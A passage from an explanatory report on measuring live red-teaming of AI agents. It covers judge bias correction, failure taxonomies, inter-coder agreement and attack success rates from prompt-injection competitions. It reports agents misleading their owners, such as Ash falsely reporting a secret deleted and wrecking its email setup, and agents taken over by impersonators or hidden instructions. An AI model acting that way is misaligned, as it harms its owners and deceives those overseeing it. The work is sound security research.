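In this example, though, the 200 hand-checked attempts alone give 25 percent with a slightly narrower interval, so the model's verdicts on the other 1,000 have not improved the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also examines a method called PPI++, which starts from the human result and adjusts it using the model's verdicts. Here it would narrow the interval to about 21 to 29 percent. The simpler correction is more useful when the share of successes differs between the hand-checked attempts and the full exercise, because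 it remains valid if the model's error rates are the same in both.

The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 60 percent and an FPR of 50 percent, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. Checking too few cases by hand can also make it unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examined whether models recommend items that don't exist in a catalogue, used only three human labels to estimate one of the judge's error rates on a film dataset. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

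The same problem arises when successful attacks are rare. In the example with 10,000 attempts, a random sample of 200 would contain about one real success, too few to estimate the TPR. Hand-checking all 145 recorded successes is better, and would leave the 45 real ones, a rate of 0.45 percent. Finding the missed successes is harder. If people check 500 of the 9,855 recorded failures and find no successes, then with 95 percent confidence, up to about 0.6 percent of all the recorded failures could still be successes. The true rate could then be between 0.45 percent and just over 1 percent.

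Comparing agents requires a separate hand-checked sample for each, because a judge's error rates can differ between them. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions, where one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. Using the same correction for both models showed a difference in the wrong direction, with high confidence. A defence can also change a judge's error rates, for example by making the agent's refusals longer or more apologetic, so the agents with and without the note need separate samples. The false-owner test has only 240 attack sessions, so the team can avoid the problem by having two people judge every session.

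## Building a classification of failures

After the judges finish, the team has a set of attacks and accidents that differ in almost every detail. It has to group them before it can count types of failure or see whether one fix would prevent several. A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning failures to them. Social scientists often derive their categories from the records, a procedure called coding, rather than writing the categories first.

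### From transcripts to a codebook

The team first chooses whether to label single actions, whole sessions, or incidents, meaning cases where an agent's action through a tool caused harm or served an attacker's goal. Whole sessions are awkward to label because one session can contain several failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows for this by giving a failed debate between agents more than one label. Labels for single actions are more precise, but people find it harder to agree on them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people traced failures in groups of agents back to their origin. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on the exact step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For most live exercises, incidents are a good compromise, provided each is linked to the logged actions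 behind it.

Suppose the two-week exercise produces 90 incidents. In a step called open coding, two people read 40 of them without a list of categories and write a short description of each failure, such as "took a display name as proof of identity" or "sent the whole thread when asked for one message". The descriptions should stick to what the log shows and leave out guesses about motive, such as "wanted to please the stranger".

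The coders then merge descriptions of the same kind of failure. "Took a display name as proof" and "believed someone who claimed to be the accountant" might both become "accepted an unverified identity". Keeping the original descriptions lets the team split the category later if the two failures turn out to need different fixes.

The next step is to write a codebook, which gives each category a definition, an example, a case that almost fits, and a rule for choosing between it and similar categories. The codebook for ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues' set of reconstructed agent failures, has useful rules of this kind. When two causes fit, labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. Sometimes the category depends on the effect of a behaviour. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent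 LLM Systems* classifies agents changing their answer during a debate as a consensus failure if the group keeps wavering, but as a recovery failure if they had the correct answer and abandoned it.

Two new coders then independently apply the codebook to the 50 incidents that nobody used to write it. Their disagreements show which definitions need revising. The team needs new incidents to test the revised codebook, because the coders will have discussed the old ones.

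*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates this loop with four AI annotators. Each round uses five transcripts, and the process stops after five rounds, or earlier if agreement reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. The coverage target is useful because a taxonomy could otherwise reach high agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to label. But agreement measured on five transcripts is very noisy, and stopping at the first good score makes it more likely that the final score is high by chance. A team should freeze the codebook, then code a larger set of transcripts once and publish the agreement figure from that set.

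The codebook also needs entries for "other" and "cannot tell". *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) sorts failures with MAST, a 2025 taxonomy for groups of agents. The paper counts runs without a recoverable transcript as failures but leaves them out of the breakdown by type. This is reasonable as long as readers can see how many runs were left out.

### Method, cause, component and harm

Many lists of failures sort them by more than one criterion. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven categories to a list the company first published in April 2025. One, the visual attack, is a method in which the attacker hides instructions in what an agent sees on a screen. Another, supply chain compromise, concerns a component, such as a third-party plugin. A third, capability disclosure, is a harm in which the agent reveals how it works.

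An attacker could hide text in an image that makes an agent list its tools. That is both a visual attack and a capability disclosure, so coders who had to pick one label might disagree even if they understood the incident the same way. Coders could avoid this by giving each incident a separate label for each question. The labels for the false owner's takeover of Ash might be as follows.

| Question | Label |
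|---|---|
| What method did the attacker use? | Impersonation in a new private channel |
| What is the suspected root cause? | The agent took a display name as proof of ownership |
| Which component failed? | The identity check, which did not carry over between channels |
| What harm followed? | Loss of memory files, and control by a stranger |

The root cause stays "suspected" until somebody tests it. The other three labels are easier to assign from the log. Separate labels also let the team check whether impersonation leads to data loss more often than other methods do, which they couldn't do with a mixed list.

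Wang and colleagues use six labels for incidents: the setting, the root cause, the type of attacker, the harm, whether reproducing the incident requires training a model, and whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. They define a class as one setting paired with one root cause. Their incidents cover ten settings and nine root causes, so 90 classes are possible, and 38 contain at least one incident.

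### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two new coders decide, for each of the 50 incidents, whether "accepted an unverified identity" applies.

| | Second coder: applies | Second coder: doesn't apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: applies | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| First coder: doesn't apply | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80 percent. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. The first coder applies the category to 44 percent of incidents and the second to 48 percent. By chance, both would apply it 0.44 × 0.48 = 21.1 percent of the time, and both would reject it 0.56 × 0.52 = 29.1 percent of the time, which makes 50.2 percent in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the coders closed:

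κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can change which of two labels looks more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels. In 66 cases it matched them on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 it matched them on the root cause. Yet kappa, which makes this correction, was 0.68 for the attacker and 0.70 for the root cause. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so two labellers who nearly always answered "none" would agree very often by chance. Chance agreement is much rarer when there are nine or more causes to choose from.

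Their main agreement figures range from 0.65, for whether the agent's decision caused the harm, to 0.88, for the type of attacker. These figures measure agreement between two AI models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, rather than between people. The models disagreed on at least one label in 134 of the 252 incidents they both labelled, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled those cases. The same model later relabelled the 72 incidents, so that check partly compares the model with its own earlier rulings. One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final root cause and attacker labels in all of them. This is reassuring, but the paper doesn't say whether the researcher labelled the incidents without seeing the final labels, which would have made the check stronger.

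### Why high agreement is not enough

Agreement shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the resulting categories group failures that belong together. Two careful people could sort every incident by the day of the week it happened and reach a kappa of 1, but those categories wouldn't help prevent the next incident.

Coders can also agree because they share a mistake. The two ROGUE-AI labellers read only the codebook and the same written record of each incident. If a record gave the wrong cause, both would probably repeat the error. A team can also raise agreement by merging every pair of categories that coders confuse, until the taxonomy is too coarse to guide a repair.

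A better test of the categories is whether they predict something not used to define them, such as which fix works. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind by trying current models on their reconstructions. Differences between root causes explained 18 percent of the variation in how often the models did harm, while differences between individual reconstructions explained 75 percent. So the root cause helps predict harm, but models can still do harm at very different rates in two reconstructions with the same root cause, and a fix for one may not work for the other.

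### Where four taxonomies came from

| Taxonomy | Raw material | Who did the sorting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 1 | Interviews, threat modelling and early experience | Microsoft's AI Red Team | A list of expected failures |
| Microsoft, version 2 | A year of red-teaming deployed agents | The same team | Seven more categories |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | More than 150,000 machine-written tags | Models and clustering software, then people | 27 attack strategies |
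| ROGUE-AI | Published reports of incidents | Models, using a written codebook | 38 classes |
| MAST | 200 transcripts from seven agent frameworks | Six expert annotators | 14 types of failure in three groups |

A taxonomy based on predictions can include failures that have not happened yet. Version 1 of Microsoft's list included ways of getting around a required human approval, and Microsoft reports that its red team later exploited this failure more consistently than any other. Microsoft also says that the year of testing falsified some of the other predictions, but it doesn't name them in its announcement, and it describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high". The people who wrote the first list also did the testing, and they may well have looked hardest for failures they had already named.

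Dziemian and colleagues instead relied mostly on software to identify the Arena's strategies. They had a model tag each submitted attack with up to eight strategies, grouped similar tags into nearly 1,000 clusters, had models summarise and thin these out, and settled the final 27 by hand. Some automation was unavoidable because no person could have read all the attacks. But the software groups similar text, and text can be similar because one person wrote it. In a separate analysis, the researchers found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and in four of the five a single participant had written every attack.

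Attackers also combined the 27 strategies, using about four per attempt. Imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3 percent, and the next two strategies succeeded 4.1 and 4.0 percent of the time. Because attempts combine strategies and the gaps are so small, the ranking is weak evidence of which strategy made an attack succeed.

MAST is the closest of the four to the procedure described above. Its team read transcripts averaging more than 15,000 lines without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts independently and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but 15 transcripts are too few to test 14 categories thoroughly. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three other annotators chose the main category of each failure from four categories derived from MAST. They reached 0.62 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. Fewer categories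 should have made their task easier, though choosing one main category is hard when several apply. A team that borrows a taxonomy should therefore measure agreement among its own coders.

New material can also reveal gaps in a classification. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that anchored on a midpoint while trying to reach consensus, a failure that fits no single MAST category cleanly. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that some MAST categories can occur only if agents communicate, so a system whose agents never communicate will look free of them. It also does not treat MAST labels as causes.

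The bigger problem for live exercises is that MAST defines failure as not achieving the intended task. An agent that sends Maria's mail to a stranger may have done exactly what the stranger asked, and a taxonomy of unfinished tasks has no obvious place for that. It would make more sense to use open coding to build the categories for what happened, and to use Microsoft's list to check whether the testers have overlooked a kind of attack.

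### A case that fits several categories

Ash's destruction of its email setup shows how much a classification depends on its unit. Shapira and colleagues cite the incident under several headings. They treat it as a false report because Ash said the secret was gone, and as a misjudgment of who knows what because Ash promised to reply only by email and then revealed the secret's existence in a public channel. They also use that disclosure to argue that agents lack a private place to deliberate.

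Much of the overlap disappears if coders treat the disclosure, the destruction and the false report as three failures. The destruction still fits more than one root cause in ROGUE-AI's codebook. The lead author kept pressing until Ash acted, which suggests "manipulation". But Ash turned to drastic measures because it couldn't delete one email, which resembles "failure escalation", where an agent's recovery from an error grows into the harm. The codebook reserves "unchecked authority" for incidents that no other cause fits, so that label doesn't apply here, even though nothing stopped a stranger from approving the reset. The rule about the cause closest to the decision probably favours manipulation, but another coder could reasonably disagree, so this would be a good boundary case to include in a codebook.

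The false report is also hard to classify, because "fabrication" requires that someone relied on the false statement, but Ash's owner found the email in his mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues also divide failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may need a different kind of system. They acknowledge that the boundary isn't always clean, and the false owner attack is an example. Their discussion classes it as fundamental, along with prompt injection, but their account of the case says that recording the owner's permanent ID would partly solve the problem on Discord. They add that other platforms may have no such ID, but then the label depends on the platform. The attack also looks more like a mistake about who was speaking, which a human receptionist could make, than a confusion of instructions with data.

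Calling a failure "fundamental" is a prediction about what engineers will be able to do, so a coder cannot confirm it by reading a log. It is more useful to record the proposed fix and test it, as the false-owner experiment does.

### Estimating what the taxonomy misses

Wang and colleagues describe their 38 classes as a lower bound. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. It relies on the classes that contain exactly one incident:

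chance that the next incident falls in an unseen class ≈ classes with one incident / all incidents

ROGUE-AI has 199 eligible incidents, and 14 of its classes contain only one. The estimated chance that the next incident will belong to a new class is therefore 14/199, or about 7 percent. This method treats an incident removed at random from the 199 as a stand-in for the next one to arrive. The removed incident's class will be missing from the other 198 only if the incident was alone in its class, which is true of 14 of them. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 12 percent.

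The result depends heavily on how finely the taxonomy divides failures. Manipulation is the only one of the nine root causes with exactly one incident, so the same calculation gives 0.5 percent for causes alone and zero for the ten settings alone. The 7 percent therefore consists mostly of new combinations of familiar settings and familiar causes. The estimate can't account for causes missing from the codebook, because the labellers had to choose from a fixed list. They may have put some incidents with unfamiliar causes in "unchecked authority", the category for cases that fit nowhere else.

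The method also assumes that the incidents are a random sample, drawn independently from the same population as the next one, but published incidents aren't. Journalists may ignore another deleted database but write about a new kind of failure, which adds to the classes with one incident and makes the estimate too high. Failures that companies keep quiet about are missing from the catalogue, so the estimate could be too low for agent failures in general. Researchers who read about one flaw also look for it in other products, so the reports aren't independent. At best, the 7 percent is a forecast for the next published incident, if reporting habits stay the same.

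Repeated incidents can make a team's taxonomy look more complete than it is. If fifteen volunteers copy one successful trick, they add fifteen incidents but no new class of failure. The team can reduce this problem by counting each copied trick once, using a log of who learned what from whom.

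## Turning counts into rates

To turn a count of judged and sorted failures into a rate, a team must choose what to divide it by, and that choice can change the rate by a factor of four. Two prize competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published enough figures to show this.

### The competitions

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios released in four weekly waves. They could write to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it read. They tried to make it leak private information, adopt a forbidden objective, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed on every one of these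 kinds of behaviour.

The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. Gray Swan paid 161 people. A prize for total successes raises the success rate by encouraging people to reuse a trick that works, while a prize for first breaks lowers it by encouraging them to try model and scenario combinations that nobody has broken. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it.

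Dziemian and colleagues published the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in March 2026. The arena had fewer participants (464) and models (13), and allowed only indirect attacks, most of which also had to stay concealed. The pilot wave used 4 scenarios, and the two main waves that followed used 37.

The Arena has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest in which people attack agents running in the frameworks that companies use in their products. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the attacks current but makes trends hard to interpret, because a lower success rate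 could result from better models or harder scenarios. Reusing a few unpublished scenarios in each round would help separate these two causes.

### What to divide by

In the Arena, each chat was one attempt against one model. Participants saw the agent's response and could then submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes therefore give very different rates depending on whether they are divided by chats or by submissions.

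| Divisor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 8,648 / 271,588 | 3.2 percent |
| Submissions | 8,648 / 67,634 | 12.8 percent |
| Participants | 8,648 / 464 | 18.6 successes each |

People mostly submitted attacks they thought had worked, so the 12.8 percent largely measures how often the judges agreed with them. The 3.2 percent is closer to the chance that an attack works, though it may be somewhat low because a successful chat that nobody submitted counts as a failure. The organisers also removed repeats of the same text against the same model in the same scenario. If someone sent one text ten times and it worked once, the result depends on which copy they kept.

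The main success rate reported for the 2025 challenge is 12.7 percent per session. Dividing successes by attempts instead gives about 3.4 percent. If the 12.7 percent was calculated across all sessions together and no session had more than one success, sessions averaged between three and four attempts.

The 12.7 percent from 2025 is a share of sessions, while the Arena's 3.2 percent is a share of attempts, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as secure. Measured by attempts, the rate barely changed, and even that comparison means little because the models, scenarios and rules were different. The mix of attacks also affects an overall rate. In 2025, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 percent. If participants had split their sessions evenly between the two, the overall rate would have been 16.4 percent with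 the same agents.

Dividing by scenarios instead of attempts also changes the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5 percent of attempts in the Arena, the lowest rate of any model, but attackers broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attempt rate is more relevant to someone who expects a few casual attacks, and the scenario rate to someone who expects a determined team. But a scenario rate means little without the number of attempts (about 12,000 here), because more attempts can raise it but never lower it.

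Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model, gives both per-attempt and per-scenario results for an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan, which makes Shade, gave it 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the models' extended reasoning on and without Anthropic's injection detectors, Shade succeeded more than three times as often on Fable 5.1 (9.26 percent of attempts) as on Claude Opus 5 (2.68 percent). The gap was much smaller by scenario, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5. If an attacker can keep trying, choosing Opus 5 would therefore help less than the attempt rates suggest.

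The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a good reason for publishing both. Shade deliberately explores many unproductive approaches, so its attempt rate depends partly on how widely it searches. The same is true of people. A participant who tries fifty unusual ideas to find one that works will have a lower success rate than one who repeats a mediocre trick, but may be more dangerous.

The most useful figure for Maria might be the share of attackers who get her mail within a stated time. Half-hour sessions, each with one attacker and a fresh agent, measure this directly.

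### The chance of at least one success

Attackers can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). The attacker needs 139 attempts for that chance to exceed 50 percent.

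The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and the Arena's results contradict this. About 12,000 attempts spread evenly over 37 scenarios come to roughly 324 per scenario. With a 0.5 percent chance per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but only 13 had one. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, and the rest is probably because some scenarios were much easier than others.

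As an extreme example, suppose that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in 5 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 95. The average success rate is 0.5 percent. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken all 5 weak ones, so the share of broken scenarios is 5 percent. If every scenario had the average success rate, the expected share would be about 39 percent.

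Published tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The table compares these results and three of Anthropic's Shade results with the formula's predictions.

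| Model | Success per try | Tries | Formula | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 77.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% | Anthropic |
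| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% | Anthropic |

The formula works fairly well for ten tries but poorly for a hundred or more, because by then the attacker has usually broken the easy cases and only the hard ones remain.

Other departures from independence help the attacker. Someone who learns from refusals, as the researcher behind Ash's "constitution" did, has a better chance on later attempts, so the formula's answer will be too low if it uses a rate from first attempts. But resending the same text to an agent that nearly always gives the same answer barely improves the attacker's chances. Anthropic also points out that a real attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get caught.

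Measuring the effect of persistence is safer than calculating it from a single rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* does this with attacks saved from the 2025 challenge. After one query, the models had failed on 20 to 60 percent of the target behaviours, and after ten, most models had failed on nearly all of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures the share of scenarios that withstand the first *k* attempts by an attacker who adapts to each result. It used teams of AI agents as the attackers and reports the share of scenarios in which no attack had succeeded after 150 queries. Organisers of a live exercise can measure the effect in the same way from its log if the log records the order of the attempts.

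### When no attack works

On 10 February, Ash refused more than fourteen attempts to make it spread hidden instructions. Taking the number as 14, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce 14 refusals in a row only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^14 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 19 percent

This is a one-sided 95 percent upper bound. An agent that fell for nearly one such attack in five could still have produced Ash's record. When the number of attempts is larger, dividing 3 by it gives almost the same bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

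The bound also assumes that attempts are independent. The fourteen attempts in Ash's case were one researcher's variations on one idea, so they probably provide less information than fourteen attacks by different people.

Larger tests have the same limitation. In one of Reflection's tests, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted all 949 injections, which gives an upper bound of 0.32 percent on the attack success rate if the trials were independent. But all 949 injections used the same template, and they were spread across only 97 user tasks. If the result depended entirely on the task, there would be only 97 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 3 percent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rightly warns that zero observed successes do not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

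### When one person makes thousands of attempts

Dziemian and colleagues give very narrow confidence intervals. For agents using tools such as calendars and online shops, the success rate was 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. The competition had enough attempts, but they came from only 464 people, so they may not have been independent.

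One person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A skilled attacker succeeds often and a beginner rarely, and both reuse their favourite ideas. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two attempts by the same person are no more alike than attempts by strangers, and 1 if they always have the same result. If each person makes *m* attempts, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is:

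effective sample = total attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

The Arena's participants averaged 585 chats each. If ρ is 0.05, which is not an extreme value, the divisor is 1 + 584 × 0.05, or about 30, and the 271,588 chats carry as much information as about 9,000 independent ones.

Even an effective sample of 9,000 is too high, because it is calculated as if everyone contributed equally. The 50 most active participants produced about 88 percent of the activity. When contributions differ, *m* has to be the size of the group that a typical *attempt* belongs to, and most attempts came from people who made thousands. If contributions were equal within the top 50 and equal within the rest, *m* is about 4,200 and the effective sample falls to roughly 1,300.

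| Assumption | Effective sample | 95 percent interval for the 3.2 percent rate |
|---|---|---|
| All chats independent | 271,588 | 3.12 to 3.25 |
| ρ = 0.05, equal contributions | about 9,000 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| ρ = 0.05, top 50 made 88 percent | about 1,300 | 2.2 to 4.1 |

The large gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 holds up with wider intervals, but smaller differences become less certain. Agents using tools failed more often than coding agents (4.82 percent against 2.51 percent), and that gap may well be real because many of the same people probably attacked both. But it comes from 18 tool scenarios and 15 coding scenarios, including the pilot, and another set of scenarios could give a different gap no matter how many people attacked them.

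Small differences between rates can be misleading. In Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning off, Shade succeeded in 0.15 percent of attempts without the injection detectors and 0.20 percent with them. Those rates amount to about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts, and the successes came from only 4 and 7 scenarios, so the detectors probably didn't make the model weaker.

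A team with the full data can use a bootstrap instead of guessing ρ. The team draws 464 participants at random from the original 464, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate from all of their attempts. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval that allows for differences between people. Reflection takes a similar approach when it compares models on benchmarks, resampling whole tasks and keeping repeated attempts at each task together.

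The design of the exercise can prevent much of the problem. In the two-week exercise with the false owner, 20 people each make six attacks on agents with the protective note and six on agents without it. With ρ at 0.05, the 120 sessions in each condition provide as much information as 96 independent ones. Limiting each person to a few sessions loses far less information than letting a handful of enthusiasts supply most of the data.

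### Hierarchical models

A bootstrap gives an honest interval for the overall rate, but it does not separate a weak agent from a strong attacker. A hierarchical model, which estimates individual people and the population they come from at the same time, can help. A simple one for a live exercise is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = overall level + attacker's skill + agent's weakness + scenario's ease

Here *p* is the chance that a given attacker succeeds against a given agent in a given scenario. The left side, called the log-odds, keeps *p* between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to. The model treats attackers' skills as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data, and it usually does the same for scenarios.

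This pulls each person's estimated rate towards the group average, and the pull is stronger for people with fewer attempts. Suppose Omar succeeds in 1 of 5 attempts and Lin in 100 of 1,000. Omar's raw rate is 20 percent and Lin's is 10, but five attempts are too few to conclude that Omar is twice as good. In a simpler model of the same family, with ρ at 0.05, the group average counts as 19 extra attempts. If that average is 3.2 percent, the extra attempts add 0.6 of a success. Omar's estimate becomes 1.6 / 24, or 6.7 percent, and Lin's becomes 100.6 / 1,019, or 9.9 percent.

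To use the model, the team also has to specify whose success rate it wants. The Arena's 3.2 percent is the rate for an average attempt, and most attempts came from the 50 busiest people. The rate for an average participant could be quite different, and may be more useful to an owner who expects many amateurs. An owner worried about professionals might look at the rate for the most skilled participants.

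No statistical model can fully correct for letting attackers choose their targets. If strong attackers choose an agent because it looks vulnerable, the model may attribute some of the agent's weakness to their skill. The team can add terms for practice and for shared tricks, but estimating each term takes data, and a small exercise will quickly run out.

### From an exercise to a deployment

None of these rates shows how many incidents a company should expect. For that, it has to add attacks that succeed to failures that happen without an attacker:

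expected incidents = *N* × *a* × *s* + *N* × (1 − *a*) × *f*

*N* is the number of interactions, *a* the share that are attacks, *s* the chance that an attack succeeds, and *f* the chance of failure when nobody is attacking.

Suppose a company runs mail agents for thousands of people like Maria, and the agents read 10 million emails a month. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack and 0.5 percent of attacks succeed, the agents face 1,000 attacks a month, of which 5 succeed. If the agents also cause harm by accident once in every million ordinary emails, there will be about 10 accidents a month. The company would do better to work on accidents first, but it could not tell this from the attack success rate alone.

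The competitions provide some evidence about *s*, but *s* varies enormously with the attack. On a benchmark of attacks saved from the Arena's rounds in early 2026, 0.1 percent of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.26 percent of Shade's. At the first rate, the company should expect 1 successful attack a month, and at the second, 93. Safeguards also affect *s*. Anthropic's detectors cut Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 2.05 percent, and the number of broken scenarios from 31 to 18.

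The Arena's conditions probably raise *s* compared with ordinary use. Attackers knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, and the organisers asked companies to turn off the filters normally used with their models. But competitors spent only a few weeks on the task, for modest prizes, and a criminal with more to gain might persist longer. Dziemian and colleagues say that the rates should not be used to measure security in real deployments.

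The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasizes large differences between models, which can help people choose one. Using the results to compare models is easier to defend than using them to forecast incidents. If the Arena's conditions made every model look ten times as vulnerable as it would be in practice, a forecast would be ten times too high, but the order of the models would stay the same.

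Neither competition provides evidence about *a*, because every participant was there to attack. The company could estimate *a* by checking a random sample of incoming mail. If reviewers read 10,000 emails and found no injections, the upper bound for *a* would be 0.03 percent, which still allows 3,000 attacks a month. Counting published incidents would not be enough to estimate *a*, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed or unreported.

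Small exercises are equally uninformative about *f*. The redesigned two-week exercise has 240 sessions of ordinary use. If no accidents occurred, the upper bound on *f* would be 1.2 percent, or 12,000 accidents per million sessions. Logs of normal operation, with state checks for harm, are a much better source for estimating *f*.

The formula gives an average, but attacks may arrive in bursts. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose all 1,000 attacks in a month are copies of one email, and its wording has a 0.5 percent chance of working on this agent. The expected number of incidents is still 5, but nothing happens in 199 months out of 200, and a thousand people lose their data in the remaining month. A company that saw no incidents for a year would learn very little about that risk.

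### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that they probably won't occur in an exercise, but they will occur in a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how often such failures happen from a small test. They measure how likely each prompt is to cause the failure, rather than recording whether it did so once. To do this, they either sample many answers or read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. A prompt that doesn't cause the failure on the first try might still cause it once in a thousand tries.

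Most prompts have almost no chance of success, so much of the risk often comes from the few most likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues found that the highest success probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They convert each prompt's success probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to a larger number of prompts.

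Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the best 1 in 100 work at least 0.1 percent of the time and the best 1 in 1,000 at least 1 percent of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 shrank the logarithm by a third. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold step also shrinks it by a third. The best prompt in 10,000 should then work about 4.6 percent of the time and the best in 100,000 about 13 percent, both well above the rate of any prompt in the test.

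When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of their misuse tests. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure expected once a decade from one expected every day, but not to rank two similar agents. Across their main tests of the most effective prompt, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

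Even weak prompts add up. If each prompt has its own probability, the formula for repeated attempts becomes:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If 10,000 prompts each work once in 10,000 tries on average, an attacker who sends each one once has a 63 percent chance of making the agent fail at least once, though no tester would have called any of the prompts a working attack.

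A live exercise could supply the prompts. The team would rerun every attack in the log, including the failures, a few hundred times against fresh copies of the agent. Dziemian and colleagues could not do this for all the Arena's attacks because there were too many, and they warn that judging each attack once may be unreliable. When they reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Rerunning every attack would be manageable for an exercise with 240 attack sessions, although a conversation in which the attacker reacts to the agent is much harder to rerun than a single message.

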